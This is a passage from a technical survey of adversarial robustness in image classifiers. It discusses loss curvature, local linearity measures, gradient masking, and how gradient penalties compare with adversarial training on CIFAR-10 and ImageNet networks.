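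Ma and colleagues found that training can lead a network into this state. They trained a CIFAR-10 network with their second-order penalty, taking the derivatives at the training images. Its average confidence on test images was 99.99%, compared with 98.11% after ordinary training and 70.33% after adversarial training. It classified 91.73% of clean images correctly and 89.24% under 20 steps of PGD at radius 8/255. Its accuracy fell to 2.86% when they attacked it with perturbations computed on a separate, undefended network. Nearly every image had an adversarial example within the radius, but PGD on the network's own gradients had not found it.

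Taking the derivatives at a random nearby point hardly helped, as accuracy under the transferred attack was still only 9.16%. Ma and colleagues then used one attack step inside half the radius to find a less confident point, and taking the derivatives there did help. The resulting network's accuracy was 56.06% under PGD on its own gradients and 79.25% under the transferred attack. Its average confidence was still 97.71%, and they suspect that some gradient masking remained.

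### Networks made of linear pieces

The usual activation function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. According to *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020), a network is piecewise linear if it combines ReLU or leaky ReLU with fully connected, convolutional or residual layers and max or average pooling. Its input space divides into regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the pixels plus a constant. The second derivatives of the logits are therefore zero at almost every image.

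The loss still curves within a region, because the softmax and the logarithm are curved. Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation*, derived its exact Hessian:

$$H = W\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^{\top}\big)W^{\top}$$

The columns of W are the gradients of the logits, and p is the vector of class probabilities. For a perturbation δ, the quantity δ^⊤Hδ is the variance of the logit changes, weighting each class by its probability. A variance cannot be negative, so the loss never curves downward inside a region. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so at most nine of the network's 3,072 curvatures are nonzero. When one class has nearly all the probability, the variance is close to zero, and so is the Hessian.

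Singla and colleagues also proved that, when a network is confident and there are many classes, the Hessian is close to rank one and its leading eigenvector is almost parallel to the gradient. They were studying saliency maps, which show how much each pixel matters to a prediction. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, adding the Hessian hardly changed the maps for confident predictions but could change them considerably for uncertain ones. They suggest that the theory also extends to adversarial examples. However, the theorem does not imply that the first-order formula predicts the loss well for confident networks, because it concerns only the direction of the curvature at the image. In logistic regression, the Hessian always has rank one and its leading eigenvector is parallel to the gradient, yet both formulas missed almost the entire increase in the earlier example.

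Curvature that comes from the boundaries between regions does not appear in H at all. Suppose that the logit margin along some direction stays at 4 up to a distance of 0.01 and then falls by 1,000 per unit of distance. A single ReLU unit can produce this shape:

$$m(z) = 4 - 1000\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z - 0.01)$$

The margin reaches zero at a distance of 0.014. At the image, the gradient and all higher derivatives along this direction are exactly zero. Taking the Hessian at an intermediate point does not work here either, because the second derivative of the margin is zero on both sides of the kink and does not exist at the kink itself.

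Ma and colleagues defend using their penalty on ReLU networks by noting that the input to a ReLU is almost never exactly zero. The derivatives therefore exist at nearly every image, but an attack moves away from the image and can cross many kinks on the way.

For the same reason, the loss of a ReLU network can be non-convex even if its Hessian has no negative eigenvalues at almost every point. *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries* (2018) illustrates this with a function that jumps up by one at two points. Its second derivative is zero everywhere else, but the function is not convex. ReLU networks cannot jump because they are continuous, but they can compute −|z|, two straight pieces that meet in a peak. The loss can therefore have ridges and peaks where a gradient-based attack stops, even if the Hessian has no negative eigenvalues wherever it is defined.

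### Measuring curvature over a distance

Instead of differentiating twice at one point, we can compute the gradient at two points and divide the difference by the distance between them:

$$Hz \approx \frac{\nabla L(x + hz) - \nabla L(x)}{h}$$

Here z is a unit vector and h is the step length. For a smooth loss, the right-hand side is the average of Hz over the step. For a ReLU network, it also includes every jump in slope that the step crosses. In the kink example, a step of 0.005 shows no change in the slope of the margin, but a step of 0.02 shows the full change of 1,000.

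Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use a finite step partly for this reason. They note that the Hessian of the logits is exactly zero in a ReLU network, but consider this result too local to matter for an attack that moves a noticeable distance. The method also takes only one more gradient computation for each product Hz and doesn't require storing H.

The curvature estimate depends strongly on the step size h, measured in units of the margin. For the earlier logistic example, with a margin of 10 and an attack that lowers it by 20, the table shows the curvature estimated with different values of h and the loss increase that the second-order formula predicts from each estimate. The true increase is 10.

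| Step h | Estimated curvature | Predicted increase |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0.000045 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.000078 | 0.017 |
| 5 | 0.0013 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.050 | 10.0 |
| 15 | 0.066 | 13.2 |
| 20 | 0.050 | 10.0 |

The prediction becomes useful only when the step reaches the decision boundary. (The exact agreement at 10 and 20 comes from the symmetry of the logistic function.) Ma and colleagues used a step of 0.01 in their penalty but wanted to cover a Euclidean radius of 1.74. Their finite difference measured curvature over less than 1% of that distance, which helps explain why the starting point mattered so much.

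A longer step can still miss curvature. If the slope rises and then falls back to its original value within the step, the gradients at the two ends are equal and the estimated curvature is zero, even though the loss has risen in between. Each measurement also covers only one direction, and the attacker may choose another.

### The local linearity measure

Both problems disappear if we measure the error in the loss itself and search the whole allowed region for the largest one. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, defined the local linearity measure as

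$$\gamma(\varepsilon, x) = \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \big|L(x+\delta) - L(x) - g\cdot\delta\big|$$

The expression between the bars is the remainder R(δ), so γ is the largest error that the first-order formula makes at any perturbation within the radius. Its definition uses only one derivative, taken at the image, but γ includes the effects of curvature of every order and of any kinks. If the loss is exactly quadratic and the radius is Euclidean, γ is ½ε² times the largest absolute curvature.

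Their Proposition 4.1 states that every perturbation δ within the radius satisfies

$$|L(x+\delta) - L(x)| \le |g\cdot\delta| + \gamma(\varepsilon, x)$$

The bound holds because the change in the loss is g·δ + R(δ), its absolute value is at most |g·δ| + |R(δ)|, and |R(δ)| is at most γ by definition.

Since |g·δ| is at most ε‖g‖_*, where ‖·‖_* is the dual norm, the worst-case loss is at most L(x) + ε‖g‖_* + γ. It is also at least L(x) + ε‖g‖_* − γ, because the perturbation that maximises g·δ raises the loss by at least ε‖g‖_* − γ. The first-order estimate of the worst-case loss, L(x) + ε‖g‖_*, is therefore off by at most γ. If the gradient and γ are both small, the worst-case increase in the loss is also small.

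Unlike the gradient, γ still reflects the danger when the logits are scaled up. In the example with a margin of 1 and a radius of 2, multiplying the logits by ten raises γ from 0.46 to almost 10, while the gradient falls 590-fold. The bound can still be loose because γ uses an absolute value, so it also counts places where the loss is lower than the linear prediction, which do not help the attacker.

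A small γ does not in general imply a small gradient, since a linear loss has a γ of zero however steep it is. But cross-entropy curves whenever the logits of different classes change by different amounts, and Qin and colleagues use this to show that γ can sometimes control the gradient term too. They approximate the remainder by ½V(δ), where V(δ) is the variance of the logit changes predicted by a linear approximation of the network at the image, again with each class weighted by its probability. If e(δ) is the error in using ½V(δ) for the remainder, then V(δ) is at most 2(γ + |e(δ)|).

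The gradient term g·δ equals the average change in the logits minus the change in the correct class's logit. If p_y is the probability of the correct class, that class alone contributes p_y(g·δ)² to the variance. It follows that

$$|g\cdot\delta| \le \sqrt{\frac{2}{p_y}\big(\gamma + |e(\delta)|\big)}$$

For the squared error, they derive a similar bound, 2√(2L(x)(γ + |e|)), which becomes tighter as the loss at the image falls.

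The cross-entropy bound is useful if the network gives the correct class a reasonable probability and the error e is small. It is weak for images that the network confidently misclassifies. At a margin of −10, the factor 1/p_y is about 22,000, and the loss is steep and almost perfectly linear. The square root weakens the bound even under good conditions. With p_y close to one and no error e, a γ of 0.01 still allows a gradient term of 0.14. Qin and colleagues, who also turned γ into a training penalty, found that penalising the gradient term separately worked better on some datasets, especially ImageNet.

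The main difficulty is computing γ, which is a maximum over the whole allowed region. At an image where the gradient is zero and the loss is close to zero, γ is nearly equal to the worst-case loss, so finding it means solving the attacker's problem, which is NP-hard. Qin and colleagues therefore estimate γ with 50 steps of PGD on the linearisation error. This search can only underestimate γ, so putting the estimate into Proposition 4.1 gives no guarantee. Like an ordinary attack, the search can also fail when the network is so confident that the loss is flat around the image, because the linearisation error then has almost no gradient there for PGD to follow.

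Another measure takes less computation because it uses random points instead of a search. As *SORA* (2026) describes it, Rocamora and colleagues pick two random points in the allowed cube and a third on the line between them. They then square the difference between the loss at the third point and the value linearly interpolated from the other two. This takes three evaluations of the loss and no input gradients. However, random points lie close together along any particular direction compared with the distance an attacker can move. Suppose the loss of a CIFAR-10 network curves only along one direction that spreads evenly over the pixels. The interpolation error, before squaring, is then on average at least 18,000 times smaller than the second-order increase available to the attacker. A low value of this measure is therefore weak evidence that γ is small.

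### One error bound for the whole network

Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, bound the same remainder, but with one number for all images:

$$\omega(\varepsilon) = \sup_{x,\;\|v\|\le\varepsilon} \Big( L(x+v) - L(x) - \nabla L(x)\cdot v \Big)$$

They call ω the modulus of continuity and describe it as the most the gradient can change within a distance ε, but the formula measures the error in the loss that such a change causes. If the gradient changes by at most K in the dual norm within that distance, ω is at most εK.

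Their loss is not the cross-entropy. It is the highest output among the wrong classes minus the output of the correct class, so it is negative exactly when the network is right. Let s be the correct class's lead, which is this loss with the sign reversed. By the same argument as in Proposition 4.1, no perturbation smaller than ε can fool the network if

$$\varepsilon\|g\|_* + \omega(\varepsilon) \le s$$

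This condition certifies the prediction, whereas Proposition 4.1 only limits the loss. It also ignores errors that help the defender, because ω has no absolute value. If the outputs are logits, multiplying them by ten multiplies all three quantities by ten and leaves the condition unchanged, so a network cannot satisfy it just by becoming more confident. The disadvantage is that ω is a worst case over all inputs, so a single region with large errors can make the bound useless for images far from it, whereas γ describes each image separately.

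Finlay and Oberman conclude that a large lead, a small gradient and a small ω are together sufficient for robustness. They use the first two to explain one form of gradient masking. A defence that raises the softmax temperature divides the logits by a constant, which shrinks the gradients of the outputs. But it also makes the probabilities more equal, which shrinks the lead, so robustness does not improve.

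Their measurements on CIFAR-10 show how much the third condition can matter. For an undefended network, the gradient had an average Euclidean length of 3.05, and ω was 1.80 at a radius of 0.5. An image with an average gradient would need a lead of about 3.3 to be certified at that radius, with more than half of this due to ω. After adversarial training at 8/255 per pixel, the average gradient length was 0.40 and ω was 0.02, so a lead of 0.22 would be enough. For a network with a weak gradient penalty, ω rose from 0.08 at radius 0.5 to 0.50 at radius 1. Doubling the radius would only quadruple a quadratic remainder, so higher-order changes probably contributed.

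Like γ, ω can only be estimated, except in the simplest networks. Finlay and Oberman sampled the linearisation error over many batches of images and perturbations, recorded the largest values and fitted an extreme-value distribution to them to estimate the true maximum. They acknowledge that the resulting bound fails on some images. For a CIFAR-10 network with a strong gradient penalty, the bound implied an error rate of at most 55.3% at radius 8/255, but their attacks succeeded on 58.7% of the images they tested.

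## Measured curvature of ordinary and adversarially trained networks

Adversarial training makes a network's loss much less curved around its test images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues showed this by measuring the curvature of the same networks before and after briefly training them on adversarial examples.

The experiments began with ordinary ResNet-18 networks, which are 18-layer convolutional networks, for CIFAR-10 and for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Each network was then fine-tuned on adversarial examples for 20 passes through the CIFAR-10 training set or 10 passes through SVHN. The examples came from DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly replaces the classifier with a linear approximation and steps towards that approximation's boundary. Adversarial training normally starts from scratch, but fine-tuning a finished network made it easier to attribute any change to the adversarial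 examples.

The 3,072 eigenvalues of the input Hessian were estimated from differences between gradients at 100 random test images, sorted for each image, and averaged across images to give a "curvature profile". In the ordinary networks, only a few eigenvalues are large. Adversarial fine-tuning greatly reduced the curvature on both datasets.

This curvature has little effect on random noise because so few directions are strongly curved. The expected curvature in a random direction is the average of all 3,072 eigenvalues, so one large eigenvalue adds only 1/3,072 of its value. It has more effect on an attack that follows the gradient, because the gradient points partly along the most curved direction. On CIFAR-10, the cosine of the angle between these two directions averaged 0.43 before fine-tuning and 0.90 after it. The largest eigenvalue's contribution to the curvature along the gradient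 is proportional to the square of this cosine. It therefore contributes roughly 18% of its value in the ordinary network and roughly 81% in the fine-tuned network, where the eigenvalue itself is much smaller.

### What an attacker gains from more steps

Curvature also affects how much an attack gains by taking several steps instead of one. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attacked both CIFAR-10 networks at a per-pixel radius of 4/255 and recorded how many test images each network still classified correctly.

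| Attack | Ordinary network | After adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| DeepFool | 11.0% | 57.5% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 0.5% | 57.2% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0.2% | 56.9% |

Going from one step to twenty costs the ordinary network 37.8 percentage points of accuracy and the fine-tuned network only 4.1.

If the loss were exactly linear within the allowed cube, its gradient would be the same throughout. Every PGD step would then push each pixel in the same direction as FGSM's single step, and both attacks would move toward the same corner. PGD can do better only if some components of the gradient change sign along the way. A small gap between the two attacks therefore suggests that the loss is nearly linear, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attribute the small gap to the lower curvature. They note the paradox that the fine-tuned network is more robust but in one sense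 easier to attack, because the simplest attack works almost as well as the one that needs the most computation.

However, the gap reveals only whether the gradient turns, and a loss can steepen without its gradient turning, as it does in logistic regression.

The alignment of gradient and curvature affects how much the gradient turns as the attacker moves. Suppose that the Hessian has a single non-zero eigenvalue and the attacker moves along the original gradient as far as the crossover radius. With a cosine of 0.43, the gradient turns by about 30 degrees. With a cosine of 0.90, it turns by about 17 degrees and grows to more than two and a half times its original length. The small gap after fine-tuning may therefore come partly from better alignment, as well as from lower curvature. A small gap is good evidence that one step finds nearly the best direction, but weaker evidence that the gradient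 at the image predicts how high the loss will rise.

The gap also depends on the radius. At 8/255, the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues was 10.3 points less accurate under 20 steps of PGD than under FGSM, even though they had trained it against PGD. The two networks differ in other ways too, but a wider gap at twice the radius is expected if the loss is close to linear only near the image.

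### Curvature relative to the gradient

A smaller Hessian may only reflect smaller gradients, so Srinivas and colleagues compared curvatures normalised by gradient size. They trained some ResNet-18 networks normally, some with a gradient penalty, and some adversarially against three steps of PGD at a Euclidean radius of 0.1. They set the penalty as high as possible without hurting accuracy. Their supplement includes the same comparison for the SVHN dataset and for VGG-11, an older convolutional design.

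| Network and dataset | Ordinary training | Gradient penalty | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 270.9 | 89.5 | 63.8 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-100 | 85.8 | 48.3 | 27.4 |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 78.2 | 39.6 | 24.5 |
| VGG-11, SVHN | 54.2 | 33.3 | 24.2 |

Adversarial training cut the normalised curvature by a factor of 2.2 to 4.2, so smaller gradients alone do not explain the smaller Hessians. The gradient-penalised networks had 38% to 76% more normalised curvature than the adversarially trained ones. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, the gradient lengths were similar, 8.86 with the gradient penalty and 7.99 with adversarial training, but the largest curvatures were 777 and 501 respectively.

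These networks are still far from linear after adversarial training. Their normalised curvature of 63.8 corresponds to a crossover radius of about 0.03, less than a third of the radius Srinivas and colleagues used in training.

They also found that gradients and Hessians were more than ten times larger on test images than on training images, while the normalised curvature of the ordinary and gradient-penalised networks differed by less than 3%. They do not identify the cause, but greater confidence on the training images would have this effect, as in the logistic regression example. The gradient penalty did not remove the difference between training and test images. Gradients measured on training images can therefore make such a network look much flatter than it is on new images.

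However, normalised curvature also depends on the scale of the logits, as the earlier example of multiplying them by ten showed. Adversarial training tends to make networks less confident, so part of the drop in the table could come from smaller logits, without any change in their shape.

Rescaling the logits does not change the decision boundary, so the boundary's curvature distinguishes between the two explanations. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured this curvature in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* for two ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10, one ordinary and one adversarially trained at radius 0.5. They used smooth activation functions so that second derivatives exist. For each of 50 test images, they found ten perpendicular directions in which the boundary is close and computed how strongly the boundary bends where each direction meets it.

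The adversarially trained network had flatter decision boundaries than the ordinary one, both near adversarial examples and between pairs of ordinary test images. The boundaries curved more within the subspaces spanned by adversarial directions than within random subspaces, and the two networks also differed more in the adversarial subspaces. A smaller test on a much larger network gave similar results. Adversarial training therefore changes the shape of the classifier as well as the scale of its logits.

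Paiton and colleagues also found errors in earlier formulas for boundary curvature. On a sphere of radius 10 in ten dimensions, every curvature should be 0.1, but one published formula was off by about 150,000 on average. These errors do not undermine the curvature profiles of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, who measured the Hessian of the cross-entropy rather than boundary curvature.

Three other recent studies relate curvature to robustness, but their measurements aren't comparable with those in the table. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, found that robust accuracy peaks when the largest second derivative of the activation function is between 4 and 10. They explain this result using a Hessian that contains derivatives with respect to the weights. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss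 Smoothing* (2025) also uses a Hessian containing such derivatives, and finds that its top eigenvalues grow with the attack's radius. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026) computes input-space eigenvalues, but for networks whose training data an attacker has tampered with.

### Two robust networks with the same derivatives

The appendix of *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba) compares three versions of the Swin Transformer, a large vision network with smooth activation functions, on ImageNet. One was trained normally, one with a penalty on the L1 norm of the input gradient at unperturbed images, and one adversarially with three-step PGD at 4/255. The gradient and curvature figures are averages over 3,200 validation images, and the linearity error is an average over 10,000.

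| Average | Ordinary | Gradient-penalised | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 28.7 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Largest absolute curvature | about 1,000,000 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Normalised curvature | about 10,000 | 2.15 | 2.17 |
| Squared linearity error | 0.00355 | 0.0000186 | 0.0000082 |

Both kinds of robust training made the gradient about 90 times smaller and the normalised curvature several thousand times smaller. *Characterising Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, a 2024 poster by Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, shows the same contrast on five example photographs, where the summed slopes range from 64 to 4,511 for ordinary networks and from 1 to 29 for robust ones.

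On unperturbed images, the two robust networks have almost identical averages, and the adversarially trained network has slightly higher normalised curvature. It is still more robust, with 56.2% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, compared with 51.6% for the other network.

The linearity error does differ between the two networks. It uses the random-point measure from Rocamora and colleagues, so it reflects behaviour away from the image. The gradient-penalised network's average squared error is 2.3 times as large, or about 1.5 times as large after taking the square root. Because the points are random, this figure probably understates the difference along an attack.

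Although the averages match, both measures vary more between images in the gradient-penalised network than in the adversarially trained one. The standard deviation of the gradient length is 0.67, compared with 0.44, and that of the largest curvature is 3.25, compared with 1.71. More images must therefore have an unusually steep and curved loss in the gradient-penalised network.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that the adversarially trained network has mostly large gradients on images that it misclassifies, while a network trained with a slightly stronger gradient penalty has small gradients on many of them. Attacking an image that is already misclassified cannot reduce robust accuracy further. If the two networks have the same average gradient size, the adversarially trained one probably has smaller gradients on the images that it classifies correctly, which are the ones an attacker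 can still turn into errors.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attacked 1,000 validation images with five steps of PGD. They then measured the loss, the summed slopes and the normalised curvature along the straight line from each original image to its attacked version.

The ordinary network's loss soon passed 6.9, the loss of a uniform guess among a thousand classes. The gradient-penalised network had a lower loss than the adversarially trained one very close to the original image, but a higher loss further out. The summed slopes of these two robust networks started at similar values, then rose faster in the gradient-penalised one. Its normalised curvature also rose sharply a short distance from the image, compared with that of the adversarially trained network.

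Two networks with nearly the same average gradient and curvature at unperturbed images behave differently inside the allowed region. This is the most direct observation that a small gradient can fail to control the worst-case loss. The effect is moderate here, since the gradient-penalised network keeps more than nine tenths of the other network's robust accuracy.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suggest that the gradient-penalised network may overfit to clean examples. Because they measured the network on validation images, this would have to mean that its loss is flatter at unperturbed photographs in general, not just its training images, than at points a short distance away. This is plausible because the penalty applies only at unperturbed images, whereas adversarial training lowers the loss at the perturbed images that the attack produces.

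Derivatives that match at the image barely limit such differences. Srinivas and colleagues proved that over a distance r the gradient can grow by at most a factor of e^(rC), where C is the largest normalised curvature in the surrounding ball. Even if the curvature never exceeded 2.15 in that ball, the bound would allow the gradient to grow almost ninefold over a distance of 1, and the attacks on these networks move the image much further than that.

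To save computation, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues estimated the largest curvature along the path with only two rounds of power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the Hessian, starting from the gradient. Two rounds can underestimate the largest curvature, particularly if its direction is far from the gradient's. The comparison also covers only one architecture.

### Crossover radii for the ImageNet networks

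The normalised curvatures indicate roughly how large a perturbation can be before the first-order formula becomes inaccurate. An ImageNet image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If an attacker changes each value by 4/255, on a scale from 0 to 1, the perturbation has Euclidean length 6.1.

To compare this length with the crossover radius, we need the units of the derivatives, which the published table does not give. The training penalty multiplies the gradient by ε/σ, where σ (0.225 in the paper, 0.224 on the poster) is the standard deviation by which ImageNet networks usually divide input pixel values. This suggests that the penalty uses derivatives with respect to the rescaled pixels. If the table does too, the length to compare is 27, not 6.1.

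Dividing 2 by the average normalised curvature gives a crossover radius of about 0.93 for both robust networks and 0.0002 for the ordinary one. For the robust networks, the full perturbation is 6.5 times as long as the crossover radius in pixel units, or 29 times in rescaled units. For the ordinary network, it is at least 30,000 times as long.

These ratios do not establish that curvature dominates even in the robust networks, because the largest eigenvalue can be misleading over such a distance. In the ordinary network, a constant curvature of one million along a perturbation of length 6.1 would raise the loss by more than 18 million. Cross-entropy becomes nearly linear once the network is confidently wrong, so such a curvature can persist only over a tiny part of the path.

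The direction of the attack also matters. An attack with a per-pixel limit moves roughly along the signs of the gradient, not along the most curved direction. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues report summed slopes averaging 37.4 for a published, adversarially trained Swin network of the same size. If the units are the same, this figure and the gradient length of 0.31 imply a cosine of about 0.31 between the gradient and the step along its signs.

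Suppose also that the curvature is positive and strongest along the gradient, as it nearly was in the fine-tuned CIFAR-10 network. The step along the signs then produces 31% of the largest possible gradient term but only about 10% of the largest possible curvature term. The two terms become equal at a distance of about 3 instead of 0.93. That distance is half the perturbation's length in pixel units and a ninth of its length in rescaled units.

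Pixel units look more plausible than rescaled units, given the same rough numbers. In pixel units, the gradient term would raise the adversarially trained network's loss by about 0.6 and the curvature term by about 1.3. In rescaled units, the total would be about 29, four times the loss of a uniform guess, for a network that still classifies more than half of the attacked images correctly. Rescaled units could still be correct if the quadratic model fails over the longer distance.

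The published figures also exaggerate the role of curvature in two other ways. Normalised curvature includes downward curvature, and the figures are averages over images whose curvature varies widely. For the ordinary network, the standard deviation is about ten times the mean, so a few extreme images dominate the average. Dividing 2 by the average curvature gives a smaller crossover radius than averaging the radii of the individual images.

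With these corrections, the gradient and curvature terms in the robust networks are probably similar in size at 4/255. This would fit the measurements along the attack path, where the slopes of both networks rose considerably.

### Curvature as a cause or a by-product

Adversarial training lowers the gradient and the curvature, moves the decision boundary away from the images and flattens it, and makes the network less confident. Comparing networks before and after this training shows that these changes occur together, but not which of them makes the network robust. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledged that low curvature could be a by-product of something more complicated, and tested this by training networks with a direct penalty on curvature.

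In the Swin comparison, the two robust networks have the same average gradient and curvature at the unperturbed images, so those averages cannot explain why one does better than the other. Differences along the attack path are a better candidate, but they partly restate the difference in performance. The rise in the loss between two points equals the slope added up along the path, so a network whose loss rises faster must have steeper slopes somewhere on the path, and its slopes can grow only if the loss curves upward. The measurements therefore show that the two networks differ in the region just outside the unperturbed images, but do not establish what in the training produced the difference.

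## Training with gradient penalties alone

Training a network with a gradient penalty and no attacked images tests whether controlling the first-order term is enough to make it robust. If small gradients at the training images kept the worst-case loss small, such a network would be about as robust as an adversarially trained one. Some researchers found the two methods equivalent, while others found that the penalty gave robust accuracy at least ten percentage points lower. Differences in attack radius and activation function explain much of this disagreement.

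### Evidence that the gradient is enough

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that vulnerability tracks the gradient norm in CIFAR-10 networks that all had six convolutional layers with ReLU activations, followed by a linear layer. They trained some networks with a penalty on the gradient's L1 norm (the sum of the slopes' absolute values) or its Euclidean norm. They trained others on attacked images, made either in one step or by seven steps of PGD, and others with a "cross-Lipschitz" penalty, which shrinks the differences between the gradients of the class scores.

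They attacked all the networks with PGD and plotted clean accuracy against vulnerability, the share of images whose predicted class an attack can change. The curves for the gradient penalties, one-step attack training and PGD training nearly coincided, except that the cross-Lipschitz penalty did clearly worse at high strengths. At the same nominal strength, each gradient penalty also closely matched the one-step attack it approximates. The choice of norm hardly mattered, because the L1 and Euclidean norms were proportional across the networks.

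They repeated the measurement on ten networks trained with the L1 penalty, using one-step attacks, iterative attacks and DeepFool. The level of vulnerability differed considerably between attacks, but under each attack it rose almost linearly with the average gradient norm. They concluded that adversarial vulnerability is largely a first-order phenomenon.

The experiments support a narrower conclusion. The PGD attack had a radius of only 1.3/255, and at such small radii gradient penalties perform almost as well as adversarial training, even in studies where they fall clearly behind at larger radii. A close relation between gradients and vulnerability also does not show that the first-order formula predicts the loss correctly. If the true increase in loss were three times the prediction in every network, gradient size would still rank the networks correctly by vulnerability.

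Their appendix reports a discrepancy of this kind. They trained more networks on CIFAR-10 images enlarged to 256 × 256 pixels, then divided the increase in loss under PGD by the attack radius to get the average slope between the original and attacked images. The slope at the original image was about half this average, so the first-order formula predicted about half of the true increase. In the quadratic model, this happens at the crossover radius. The attack radius was only 0.08% of the pixel range, or 0.2/255.

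The enlarged images have 64 times as many pixel values. If the per-pixel crossover radius shrinks with the square root of the number of pixel values, as in the earlier estimate, it would be about 1.6/255 at the original image size. This rough calculation suggests that curvature was not negligible even at 1.3/255. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that the steeper surroundings may explain why training against iterative attacks works better in practice than training against FGSM.

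Like Srinivas and colleagues, they found much larger gradients on test images than on training images. After about 50 passes through the data, the average gradient norm kept falling on training images but rose on test images, unless the regularisation was very strong. This problem would exist even if the loss had no curvature.

Gradients also help distinguish vulnerable images from robust ones within a single network. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* reports the summed slopes of a published, adversarially trained Swin Transformer on 10,000 ImageNet images. They averaged 11.0 on images the network still classified correctly after ten steps of PGD at 4/255, and 75.9 on the rest. The second group includes images the network misclassified before any attack. Gradients tend to be large on such images, so these figures exaggerate the contrast between vulnerable and robust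 images.

The same measurements include a counterexample. An ordinary ResNet-50 withstood the PGD attack on 0.25% of the images (about 25), and its summed slopes there averaged only 0.03. For a slope that small, the first-order formula predicts a loss increase of at most about 0.002, far too little to cause an error. But AutoAttack reduced the network's accuracy to zero, so it caused errors on those images too.

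### Results at larger radii

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2018) proposed a penalty on the squared Euclidean norm of the input gradient as a defence against adversarial attacks. When Finlay and Oberman reviewed this and similar proposals a year later, they described the experimental evidence as mixed and noted that gradient penalties had not yet matched multi-step adversarial training. They also used a squared norm, but replaced double backpropagation with a finite difference:

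$$|g|^2 \approx \left(\frac{L(x+hd)-L(x)}{h}\right)^2$$

Here d is a unit vector along the gradient and h is a step of 0.01. For attacks with a per-pixel limit, d points along the signs of the gradient instead, which gives a multiple of the gradient's squared L1 norm. Because training treats d as fixed, it never has to differentiate a gradient. On CIFAR-10 this method was roughly 50% faster than double backpropagation.

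The finite difference contains the remainder R(hd) as well as the linear term, so Finlay and Oberman argue that their penalty also discourages nonlinearity. The penalty can do this directly only very close to the image, because its step is as short as the one Ma and colleagues used.

They tested ReLU networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, using PGD and three other attacks and keeping the best result for each image. The table shows their error rates as accuracies. The training times are for a single graphics card.

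| Training | Clean | 2/255 | 8/255 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.6% | 29.2% | 1.1% | 2.1 |
| Gradient penalty, weight 0.1 | 93.6% | 75.1% | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| Gradient penalty, weight 1 | 91.0% | 81.5% | 41.3% | 5.2 |
| Adversarial, 2/255 | 93.8% | 83.2% | 46.1% | 10.8 |
| Adversarial, 8/255 | 83.7% | 77.1% | 54.0% | 12.1 |

Even the stronger penalty takes less than half as long as adversarial training and gives most of its benefit at 2/255. Finlay and Oberman put the advantage of adversarial training at about 5 points. That holds for the network adversarially trained at 2/255, but the one trained at 8/255 beats the penalty by 12.7 points at that radius.

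The comparison with the network trained at 2/255 is more informative, because that network has higher accuracy than the penalised one in all three columns. Better clean accuracy therefore does not explain the penalised network's lower robustness at 8/255. At 2/255, the difference of 1.7 points could be due to chance in a sample of 1,000 images.

The penalty looked better under the Euclidean norm. The smallest successful perturbation had an average length of 0.81 for a strongly penalised network and 0.74 for the network adversarially trained at 8/255. However, that adversarial training had used attacks with a per-pixel limit, whereas the penalty was designed for Euclidean attacks. The penalised network also misclassified 20.3% of clean images, compared with 16.3% for the adversarially trained network.

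Finlay and Oberman trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with the Euclidean penalty in 34 hours on four graphics cards; ordinary training took 20 hours. They counted a prediction as correct if the right class was among the network's top five. The penalty lowered clean accuracy from 93.1% to 89.7% and raised accuracy at 2/255 from 9.8% to 47.2%. At 8/255, accuracy rose only from 1.1% to 4.1%.

The decline is steep, but 8/255 is twice the usual ImageNet radius, and they had no adversarially trained network for comparison. They also trained with a Euclidean penalty but attacked with a per-pixel limit. The experiment shows that gradient penalties can be used on large datasets, but we can't infer from it how much robustness was lost by omitting the higher-order terms.

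Ma and colleagues directly compared this approach with adversarial training on CIFAR-10. They trained a small network, ResNet-10, to minimise the first-order estimate of the worst-case loss at 8/255, a method they call FOAR. The version in their main comparison reached 32.28% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, while adversarial training with ten PGD steps reached 42.86%. FOAR was also much less accurate on clean images, at 65.84% against 80.64%.

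This version of FOAR takes the derivatives at a point reached by one attack step, as does the better version of Ma and colleagues' second-order penalty, so it is not a pure gradient penalty at the original image. When they took the derivatives at the original image, accuracy under PGD was 23.65%, more than 19 points below adversarial training. They took the low scores as a reason to add the second-order term. But the scores could also be low because training failed to make the penalty small, which the ReLU in their networks can cause.

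### A gradient penalty on a vision transformer

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues obtained much better results with the gradient-penalised Swin Transformer from the curvature measurements above, which has smooth activation functions. They trained it on ImageNet with the objective

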